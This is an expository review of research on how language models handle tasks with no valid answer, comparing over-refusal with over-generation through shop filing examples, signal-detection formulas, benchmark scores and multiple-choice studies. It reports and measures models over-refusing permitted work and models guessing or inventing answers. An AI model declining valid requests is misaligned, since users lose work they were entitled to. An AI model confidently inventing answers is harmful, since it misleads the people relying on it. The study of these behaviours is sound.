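# Refusing too much or inventing too much: how frontier and smaller language models behave when no valid answer exists

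## What counts as refusing too much and inventing too much

Suppose an online shop asks a large language model to file each customer message under one of five categories: billing, delivery, returns, account access or faulty product. A customer writes to ask whether the shop would sponsor a school football team. None of the five categories fits. The model can return an empty list, or reply that this is a sponsorship request and that no category covers it. It can also pick the nearest category, perhaps billing, since sponsorship involves money. Or it can invent a sixth category, "sponsorship", which the shop's software does not recognise.

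Designers of customer-service software met this problem before the current models existed. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call a message out-of-scope when it matches none of the "intents", or kinds of request, that a system supports. Their dataset holds 22,500 short queries that each belong to one of 150 intents and 1,200 that belong to none. The out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", look much like the rest. Some came from crowd workers who had tried to write a query for a supported intent but wrote one that matched none. When the researchers steered workers towards unsupported topics instead, only about 69% of the resulting queries were out-of-scope, which suggests how unclear the boundary of a category list can be.

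A conventional classifier cannot invent a category. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained one on 75 intents from a single application, and its output layer could produce only those 75. A language model writes free text, which a further step must map to a label (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). This freedom lets a model explain its answer, but it also lets the model produce a label outside the allowed set. Invented labels can sound plausible. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) lists "shipping-issue" and "return-issue" among those that models made up when sorting text into a fixed set. A strict output format such as OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* blocks values outside a list that the developer supplies, but if that list doesn't include "none", the model also has little room to decline.

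### The two errors

Over-generation means producing an answer, a choice or an action when no valid one exists. Filing the sponsorship request under billing is over-generation, and so is inventing a category for it. The billing case is a type of over-generation called stretching, in which the model treats a loosely related option as if it fitted.

Over-refusal means declining when a valid and permitted answer exists. Declining covers any reply without a substantive answer, such as an empty list, "none", "I don't know", "cannot solve" or a refusal that gives its reasons. An empty list is the correct reply to the sponsorship request, but it would be over-refusal if the customer had written about, for example, a parcel that never arrived.

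| Reply | Sponsorship request (nothing fits) | Missing parcel ("delivery" fits) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Correct | Over-refusal |
| Explanation that nothing fits | Correct | Over-refusal |
| Nearest existing category | Over-generation, by stretching | Correct |
| Invented sixth category | Over-generation | Ordinary mistake |

An ordinary mistake is a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. Not all researchers separate it from over-generation. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) counts both as false positives, while *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, counts them separately. When a task has several right answers, a reply can also invent too much or refuse too much in part. On the multi-answer questions in *FrontierMat* (2026), a test about materials research, a model can add options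 that the underlying study did not support or leave out options that it did.

Hedged replies, such as "I can't be certain, but this is probably billing", are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues call these partial abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define abstention broadly enough to include replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which concerns questions about images, labels any reply that commits to an answer as an attempt, even if it also contains words of refusal. The same sentence could therefore count as proper caution in one study and over-generation in another. For a filing task, it seems better to count hedged replies as attempts, because software that receives "probably billing" will most likely send the message to billing.

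Both definitions also depend on somebody's judgement of what fits. The instructions in *Agentic Clustering* (2026) reserve an "Out of scope" category for text that is "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit", which is a fine distinction. The classifier treated "sorry i missed that" as an apology and marked it out of scope, but the answer key labels it a request to repeat something, so this is a clear over-refusal. For "give me the weather forecast for today", the key is wrong. It marks the query out of scope although the list has a weather category, so a model that sensibly picks weather appears to over-generate.

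Larson and colleagues worried mainly about systems treating out-of-scope queries as in scope, because the user then gets a completely wrong response, whereas a fallback message only prompts another try. That ranking suits a chat window, but a shop whose staff must read every unfiled message by hand might rank the errors differently.

### Kinds of task with no valid answer

The category list had no right option, and multiple-choice tests reproduce that situation under controlled conditions. Madhusudhan and colleagues assembled 2,900 questions with five options each, one of which was always "I Don't Know/None of the Above". They replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one in half of the questions, so declining was right on those and wrong on the rest.

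Other tasks are impossible as stated. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes problems that ask about a physical state that cannot exist, such as the bending moment left in a structure after a load greater than the one that makes it collapse. The calculation can still yield a number, so the impossibility is easy to miss. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models face problems with no feasible solution, first as open tasks and then as a choice among given answers, with or without a "none of the above" option.

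Unknown facts fit the definition less well. Sometimes nobody knows the answer, as with an unproved conjecture or next year's election. But *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) also lists events later than a model's training data and obscure facts missing from that data. Questions about these later events and obscure facts have true answers, which a model could guess correctly, and a question that one model should decline may be easy for another. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses lottery, basketball and market data, which have definite answers that a model may or may not be able to supply. Whether a model should decline such questions depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how confident we require it to be before it answers.

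A document may not contain the answer to the question. Wen and colleagues describe several reading tests of this kind. Some pair a question with an irrelevant passage, and one removes the paragraphs that held the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. They give the example of a dog prescribed 5 mg of medication per kilogram, where the dose can't be calculated without the dog's weight. The corresponding over-refusal is hedging when the passage does contain the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) includes this in its list of failures.

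Finally, many models can operate other software, which developers call tools, but the available tools may not suit the request. If a user asks for a train ticket and the model can only look up weather and send email, it should reply that it can't book one. Over-generation here means taking an action, such as emailing a made-up booking address, which can be harder to undo than a false statement.

These five kinds overlap, and some cases are borderline. Kirichenko and colleagues use six scenarios, including questions with a false premise, questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint, and questions where the user's intention is unclear. A question with a false premise is much like an impossible problem. When the intention is unclear, the most useful reply is often a clarifying question, which counts as declining only because it withholds a definite answer for the moment.

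### Safety refusals

A model may also decline a request because it seems harmful, whether or not it could answer. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish refusals where the model *cannot* comply from those where it *should not*. Both reasons can apply to the same request, as when someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched prompts to separate knowledge-based refusals from safety-based ones. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The model should say it does not know if the person is fictional, since no number exists, and decline on privacy grounds if the person is real and the information is sensitive. Each prompt has a near-identical control that the model should answer normally.

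A model can reply "I can't help with that" both when a request is harmful and when it doesn't know the answer, so counting refusals without their reasons mixes the two. The two kinds of refusal may also overlap inside the model. Son and colleagues examined the internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its reply) of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a retrained version of each. For each kind of refusal, they measured the average shift in activations from the answerable control to the refused prompt. At the point of closest agreement, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so part of each shift was specific to its kind. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might therefore also make it more likely to say that it does not know. However, the researchers kept only prompts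 on which all six models already behaved as intended, so their cases were unusually clean.

### What "more capable" means

A model's capability tier is its place among its contemporaries or within its maker's range. Anthropic offers Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable, and Google offers Gemini Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, in the same order. People often call the lower tiers "small", but size strictly means parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. Many makers do not publish this number for their commercial models, so researchers use other measures, which can rank the same models differently.

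Parameter counts are clearest for openly released model families. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but the later Llama 3.3 also has 70 billion, so two models of equal size can come from different generations. Models of different sizes in the same family are also not always trained the same way. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* considers probable differences in tuning recipes a more likely cause than size for one uneven result within the Qwen2.5 family.

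Release date can also mislead, because a new budget model may outperform an old flagship. The engineering study puts "older and smaller models" in one group, so the effects of age and size can't be separated. Price depends on competition and the maker's desired margin as well as computing costs, and it can change suddenly while the model stays the same.

Benchmark scores are hard to use for judging caution, because a test that counts every refusal as a failure will rank a cautious model low even if it could have solved the problems. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models had to find the smallest set of features that accounts for a decision. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 58% of episodes and the higher-tier Sonnet 5 in 50%, a gap that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). But in 55 of its 120 episodes, Sonnet twice wrote prose where the test required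 a machine-readable command, and so scored zero. It was right on about 60 of the other 65. Opus 5 was right on all 21 episodes that it did not refuse, though those were easier than average.

Two facts about training apply across the tiers. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Everything after that stage is called post-training, which includes practice on example instructions, learning from human preferences and reinforcement learning. Models pick up most of their habits of refusal during post-training. Reasoning models are trained further to write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually with rewards for correct results in fields such as mathematics and coding.

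### The claim in three parts

The pattern at issue is that the most capable models lean towards declining while smaller ones stretch loose options to fit. It contains three hypotheses, which can hold or fail separately:

- (a) Stronger models decline more often when nothing valid exists.
- (b) Stronger models also decline more often when something valid exists.
- (c) Smaller models stretch: when nothing valid exists, they settle on a loosely related option.

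In the shop example, sponsorship requests test (a) and missing parcels test (b). Both are needed because a model that always returned an empty list would look perfect on the sponsorship requests. If (a) holds and (b) fails, stronger models are better at telling the two kinds of message apart (discrimination), which would be a plain improvement. If both hold, stronger models may just demand more confidence before they answer (a higher decision threshold), and their caution would leave missing parcels unfiled.

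Hypothesis (c) is more specific than the reverse of (a). A small model that fails to decline may have invented a category, garbled its output or picked the first option on the list, and none of those is stretching. Establishing (c) requires checking whether the wrong option the model chose is related to the message. Small models might also decline often because they fail to recognise a valid answer when there is one, in which case hypothesis (b) would predict the wrong direction.

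## How the choice between answering and declining can be measured

Hypotheses (a) and (b) are both about how often a model declines. Whether that is too often depends on how serious a mistake would be, so we first need a rule for when a model should answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering. Answering pays when this is more than zero, which rearranges to:

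p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making, and most popular benchmarks score this way, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. With a penalty of 9, a model needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule and point out an equivalent way to score: give nothing for a wrong answer and partial credit of λ/(1 + λ) for declining. A penalty of 3 then amounts to 75% credit for "I don't know". (An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

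When no valid answer exists, p is zero, so any penalty makes declining the better choice. But the model usually can't determine with certainty whether a valid answer exists. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance that some category fits a message and, if one does, a 90% chance of picking the right one. Then p is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so it should answer if λ is 1 and decline if λ is 3.

This rule gives zero for every decline, right or wrong. A shop might instead count "nothing fits" as a correct result worth a full point. If q is the chance that nothing fits, answering then has the higher expected score only when p exceeds (q + λ)/(1 + λ). For the model above, q is 30%, so at λ = 1 the threshold rises from 50% to 65%, and the model should now decline. Two tests with the same penalty for wrong answers can therefore favour different behaviour if they score declines differently.

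The rule also assumes that the model can estimate p reasonably well. Kalai and colleagues checked this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With the scoring rule added to each question, the models declined more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

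### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures discrimination and the decision threshold separately.

Suppose the shop's model scores how well the best category fits each message, and declines to answer when the score is below a set level, called the decision threshold. Messages that have a valid category score higher on average than those that don't, but the two groups' scores overlap. Discrimination is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of scores within each group.

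Suppose a model scores each message and declines those that score below a threshold. Scores for valid messages and for messages that fit nothing each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and messages that fit nothing average 0. If valid messages average 3 for a stronger model, a threshold midway, at 1.5, makes it wrongly decline about 7% of valid messages and wrongly answer about 7% of those that fit nothing. If they average only 1 for a weaker model, a midway threshold of 0.5 raises both error rates to about 31%. Raising the weaker model's threshold to 1.5 would make it decline 93% of the messages that fit nothing, but it would also decline about 69% of valid messages, because the threshold would be above their average score.

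| Invented model | Threshold | Declines when nothing fits | Declines when a category fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (separation 3) | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |
| Weaker (separation 1) | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Weaker, threshold raised | 1.5 | 93% | 69% |

Someone who tested only sponsorship requests and the like would see no difference between the first row and the last.

Researchers can't usually see a fit score, but they can work backwards from the two rates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, where H is the rate of "hits", FA is the rate of "false alarms", and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 93.3% becomes 1.5):

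d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, and c, the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint. If correct declines count as hits and incorrect declines count as false alarms, the three rows of the table have d′ values of 3, 1 and 1, and c values of 0, 0 and −1. Raising the weaker model's threshold changed c but not d′.

The meaning of c's sign depends on which response a paper counts as a hit. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether tool-using models decline to act when they should, counts a correct decline as a hit, so a positive c means the model leans towards acting. Dong and colleagues count a correct action as a hit, so a positive c means the model is reluctant to act. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to safety refusals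 and counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit, so a lower c means more refusing, as in *AgentAbstain*.

In Liu and colleagues' results, only this kind of analysis clearly separates GPT-5.5 from Claude Opus 4.7. The two models told the cases apart about equally well, with nearly the same discrimination (1.78 for GPT-5.5 and 1.73 for Opus), but GPT-5.5 was readier to act, with a c of 0.47 compared with 0.01 for Opus. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes the same distinction for hallucination, which can come from missing knowledge or from too low a threshold for asserting things.

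The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%. If a model declines all 30 of 30 impossible problems, H is 100% and d′ becomes infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a common fix, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total. Here that gives 30.5 out of 31, or about 98%. In small tests, then, a very high d′ partly reflects the correction. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal spread, and two rates per model aren't enough to check that.

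The threshold that suits a model depends on its discrimination. Suppose that half the shop's messages fit nothing, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and both invented models always pick the right category when there is one. Each should then answer only when the fit score implies at least a 75% chance that something fits. For the stronger model, that score is about 1.9, which leads it to decline 97% of the messages that fit nothing and 13% of the valid ones. For the weaker model, it is about 1.6, which leads it to decline 95% of the messages that fit nothing and 73% of the valid ones. So if both models use the threshold that suits their ability, the weaker one over-refuses far more, the opposite of hypothesis (b). If stronger models turn out to over-refuse more, it is probably because they answer only when more certain than weaker models need to be, perhaps as a result of their training.

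The best threshold also depends on the share of messages that fit nothing. If that share is only 5%, roughly as in Larson and colleagues' dataset, the weaker model does best by declining 9% of those messages and 1% of the rest, since most of the messages it flags would be false alarms. A threshold that seems to decline too few messages on a test with equal numbers of each kind may therefore be sensible in the shop.

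### Why one rate misleads

Some tests contain only cases that a model should decline. One experiment in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, without supplying evidence, and counts every reply except an abstention as a hallucination. This is a fair way to check whether a safeguard triggers, but it can't detect over-refusal.

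Over-refusal can inflate a model's score on questions that have no valid answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. The models that abstained most often on these also tended to abstain relatively often on real concepts, so their good results probably came partly from a general reluctance to answer.

A simple remedy is Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that subtracts the rate of false declines from the rate of correct declines. A model that always declines scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never declines scores 0 − 0 = 0. Declining at random also averages 0, while declining only the questions without a valid answer, and all of them, scores 1. The hypothetical stronger model has a J of 0.87, and the weaker one has a J of 0.38 with its threshold midway and 0.24 with it raised. Unlike d′, J changes when the threshold moves, so a low J may come from poor discrimination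 or a badly placed threshold.

J can also be negative. In the mechanics problems of Yang and Wang's *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of 30 flawed problems and 14 of the 30 valid versions, so its J is −0.13. Its results on the flawed problems alone might have suggested a modest ability to spot flaws.

J does not show which way a model errs, so it should be reported with the two rates it is calculated from. Dong and colleagues compare two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on When2Call, a test of when a model should call a tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on cases that need a tool call and cases that don't) were 0.65 and 0.64, or a J of about 0.30 and 0.28. But gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't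 have.

It also gives both rates equal weight, even when one kind of case is rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 messages fit nothing. With its raised threshold, the weaker invented model would misfile 3 of those 50 and leave 657 of the 950 valid messages unfiled. With the threshold midway, it would misfile 15 and leave 293 valid messages unfiled. Which threshold is better depends on how much each kind of error harms the shop.

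None of these numbers tests hypothesis (c), since they ignore which option a model chose.

### The scores in AA-Omniscience

Factual questions need different measures, because the question usually has an answer and the doubt is whether the model knows it. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 difficult questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a prominent example. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, since declining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. They define three scores:

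- **Accuracy** = correct ÷ all questions
- **Net score** = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- **Hallucination rate** = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The paper calls the net score the Omniscience Index. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the name "Net Score" and keeps the same definition of the hallucination rate.

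The net score is the answering rule with λ = 1, so answering pays above a 50% chance of being right. Partially correct replies earn nothing and lose nothing, like declining. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out altogether. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer among the questions it failed to get right, which is easy to misread as the share of its answers that were wrong. Three invented models facing 100 questions show the difference:

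| Invented model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 25% |
| Poorly informed | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | (no answers) |

The first two models give the same number of wrong answers. The poorly informed one has half the hallucination rate because it declines many more questions, but the answers it does give are twice as likely to be wrong. The silent model has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless because it never answers.

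Claude 4.5 Haiku is a similar case among real models. It had a low hallucination rate of 26% in the paper, but with an accuracy of 16%, it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right. The net score would show this, but it also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. None came close, as even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

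Neither score measures over-refusal. When a model says it doesn't know the date of a treaty, the grader can't tell whether it would have given the right date if pressed. The questions aren't sorted into those the model should answer and those it should decline, so J and d′ can't be calculated from these results.

### Testing in pairs

When researchers build the test cases themselves, they can take a problem with a valid answer and change one detail so that it no longer has one. A good model answers the first version and declines the second. Since the topic, length and wording stay almost the same, a difference in behaviour most likely comes from the change. Liu and colleagues built 263 such pairs by altering the user's request, a tool or the state of a simulated software environment.

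Paired tests give credit only when a model acts correctly on one half of a pair and declines the other. A model that always acts or always declines fails half of every pair, so it scores 0%. A model that declines at random with probability r gets both halves right with probability at most r(1 − r), which peaks at 25% when r is one half. A score well above 25% therefore requires some ability to tell when to decline.

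Models with similar paired scores can still differ in how well they act and how well they decline. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had paired scores of 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined, while the figures for Opus were 76.5% and 79.0%.

A model can also fail a pair because the valid half is too hard for it. Liu and colleagues therefore report a second figure, the rate of correct declines among pairs whose valid half the model completed. This separates the ability to decline from the ability to solve the task, but it scores each model on its own set of pairs, and a weaker model's set will tend to be easier. Yang and Wang compare two models only on pairs whose valid half both solved, which is fairer but shrinks an already small sample.

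How a test defines declining can matter as much as the test's design. Some models stop without acting or saying why. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. If they counted it as a success, the paired score of Kimi K2.5, which often stops this way, would rise from 33.5% to 57.6%. Declining also seems less stable than acting. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed between runs on 16.2% of the tasks it should have declined and on 9.6% of the others. Even with 263 pairs, a model's paired score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so small gaps between models mean little.

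Dong and colleagues extend the use of paired questions, and their results bear directly on the claim about model size. They ask models whether using a certain tool is wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Both questions require the same knowledge but have opposite answers. A fixed rule computes how much the tool would help or harm, which gives every model the same scale with the same zero point. They argue that without this shared scale, a threshold measured on one test can't be compared with one from another, because each depends on that test's mix of examples.

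The study tested 44 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, discrimination generally rose with size. Most models whose threshold the study could measure well answered yes less often than the rule warranted, but across all models this reluctance was unrelated to size. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds on opposite sides of zero. Within several families the larger models were less reluctant, though part of that trend follows from their better discrimination. These results favour the view that larger models are better at telling cases apart, and do not support the view that they are more cautious.

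It is uncertain how far that carries over to other tasks. These were yes-or-no questions about physical tools, and nearly all the models answered without writing out their reasoning. When Dong and colleagues reversed the wording, so that "no" meant "use the tool", they found that the reluctance of four models was mostly a preference for the word "no". A model's threshold on these questions also did not consistently predict its threshold on other tests.

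## Choosing from a list that holds no right option

Dong and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so a model could always reject a tool by answering "no". When every option on a list is wrong, a model can avoid a mistake only by breaking the format. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) ran an early, simple test of this in *Wait, that's not an option*. They asked models for sums such as 59 + 63, offered two wrong totals labelled A and B, and added the instruction "Respond solely with A or B." A reply succeeded if the model pointed out that neither total was right or gave the correct one.

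### Two wrong totals

Each sum came with one of three prompts. The easy prompt included a warning that the answer might not be among the options, the standard prompt added nothing, and the hard prompt required the model to choose exactly one option. In a separate control test where one of the two totals was right, the models picked it in 84% to 100% of cases, so poor arithmetic can't explain most of the failures when both totals were wrong.

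| Model | Easy (warned) | Standard | Hard (told to choose) | Control (one total right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 60% | 50% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 58% | 14% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
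| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 28% | 2.5% | 15.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 90.9% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 88.2% | 39% | 55.5% | 95.5% |

Góral and colleagues conclude, mainly from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, that larger models are better at noticing when the right answer is missing. Their results give this some support. Averaged over the three prompts, the Llama scores rise with model size from 0% to 65% to 78%. Across all the models, the score also correlates with accuracy on the control test (r of about 0.7).

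Scores track model size less consistently under the standard prompt, which is closest to ordinary use. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70B version, and GPT-4o never detected a missing answer, while the smaller version apparently detected one more than half the time. Gemini fits the size trend, and the Claude 3 models all scored close to zero. The researchers report that Qwen2.5 models improved with size up to 32 billion parameters, but the 32B rows of their main table are blank.

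GPT-4o mini's score is also doubtful. In an appendix, Góral and colleagues counted which wrong total the models chose under the standard prompt. Those counts imply that GPT-4o mini noticed the problem in about 11% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in about 16%, far below the 58% and 60% in the main results. If the lower figures are right, GPT-4o mini is still ahead of GPT-4o, but by much less, and Llama 3.1 405B is clearly ahead of the 70B version.

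Another problem is that the test doesn't separate failing to notice that both options are wrong from obeying the instruction to choose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 99% of the sums when the prompt warned it and on 0.1% when it didn't. It could evidently detect that both totals were wrong, but it followed the instruction to reply with a letter unless the prompt allowed it to say so. In one comparison, removing "Respond solely with A or B" raised the score under the standard prompt from 9% to 84%. GPT-4o almost never broke the format over a wrong sum, but it often did when the options were dangerous. On 50 questions whose options were all unsafe or plainly wrong, such as ways of cleaning with bleach, it declined 88% of the time under the standard prompt, compared with 80% for GPT-4o mini. So a low score on the sums may only mean that a model follows the instruction when a wrong answer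 would do no harm.

This also helps to explain the comparison between base models, which have had no post-training, and tuned ones. Under the standard prompt, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 80% of the sums and the tuned version on 39%. The scores were 41% and 0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% and 16% for Qwen2-Math-7B. A 7-billion-parameter base model did better than any tuned Llama. But a base model has had little practice in obeying instructions, so it may write out the true total because that is how worked sums usually continue. In one reply, Qwen2-Math-7B wrote that 122 wasn't among the options, then invented and answered further questions.

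But tuning doesn't always lower the score. DeepSeekMath-7B went from 92% as a base model to 12% after instruction tuning, then to 100% after further training on preferences. Post-training changed its score by more than the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, without changing the number of parameters. On general-knowledge questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B lost its advantage over the tuned one.

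Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which noticed missing answers, also picked the right total in 94.5% and 100% of control cases, respectively, so they could not have refused often when the right total was listed. On sums, at least, their results support hypothesis (a) but not (b).

### Is the wrong choice a stretch?

A model that stretches to make an option fit should prefer the wrong total closer to the correct one. This does happen in individual cases. For example, when asked to think step by step about 59 + 63, Claude 3 Haiku worked out 122 and then answered "B. 123" rather than "A. 117". Over the whole dataset, though, the three models tested chose the closer total only about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

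Góral and colleagues also replaced the wrong totals with unrelated nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". Two budget models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, consistently picked one of the nouns, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base Qwen2-Math-7B refused every time. Choosing "apple" as the answer to a sum is over-generation but not stretching, because no option is loosely related to the question. The budget models seem to have been following the instruction to pick a letter, regardless of what it stood for. That counts against hypothesis (c), although this test is a poor guide to lists where some options are nearly right.

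Some people make the same kind of mistake. The researchers gave 50 volunteers a quiz of 30 sums, three of which had no right option, and a text box where they could write anything. The volunteers averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums, but 14 caught none of the three trick questions. The researchers report that volunteers caught 2.02 of the three on average, but also that another 15 volunteers missed exactly one. These figures conflict, because the average could then be at most 1.86. It is therefore unclear how people compare with the models.

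Góral and colleagues published the work at a leading language-technology conference in July 2025, but they ran the models in August and September 2024, so the scores are for models that are now several generations old.

### The least incorrect option

A model can calculate the exact answer to a sum before it looks at the options, but on a knowledge question it may have to compare the options with each other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, suggest that models answer multiple-choice questions by ranking the options. On an ordinary test, a model that always ranks the right option first gets full marks, even if it would also have accepted the second and third options.

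To check, they took questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every order of the options, to filter out most lucky guesses. They then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. A model that treats only the right option as correct should mark it true and the others false.

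On the MMLU questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% and rejected 73%. Larger models did not consistently reject more wrong options. GPT-4o rejected more than GPT-4o mini (66%), but Llama 3 70B rejected slightly fewer than the 8B version (44%), and on the medical questions its rejection rate was ten percentage points lower. Each model had its own set of questions, so these comparisons are rough.

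Wang and colleagues also looked at questions the models had got wrong. When the models could select every option that seemed correct, they included the right one in 79% to 94% of cases, so they had often ranked another option above a right answer they would also accept. This is close to the mechanism that hypothesis (c) needs. If a model merely picks the best available option, removing the right one will not make it stop, because another option then ranks first.

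### Adding "none of the above"

The obvious remedy is to give the model a way to decline. Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "None of the above" in the questions that each model had answered reliably. With four options, random guessing would pick that option 25% of the time.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" when it was right (MMLU) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.3% |
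| Llama 3 70B | 22.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |

Five of the seven models did no better than guessing on questions whose answers they knew. GPT-4o did best, well ahead of GPT-4o mini. In another version, the researchers replaced the right option with meaningless characters and told the models that they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so for about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o mini for about 33%, whereas GPT-4o mini had ranked above GPT-4o on the sums. The questions differ, but most likely GPT-4o recognised missing answers better and also followed the requested format more strictly, so its advantage appeared only when the format allowed it to decline.

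Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, repeated the test with 28 models, from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, and let them reason step by step before answering. They first removed MMLU questions that would become invalid if the right answer were replaced. For example, if the right answer to a question about prenatal development is "a fetus", replacing it leaves "an embryo" as a defensible choice.

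Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer. In a third version, where "None of the above" replaced a wrong option and the right answer stayed in the list, accuracy was 67.4%.

| Model | Original questions | "None" is right | "None" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 62.6% | 27.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.9% | 40.5% | 66.1% |
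| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2% | 41.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.1% | 53.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.2% | 20.0% | 44.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.2% | 38.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 31.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4% | 46.1% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 84.5% | 32.8% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.7% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 60.3% | 80.8% |

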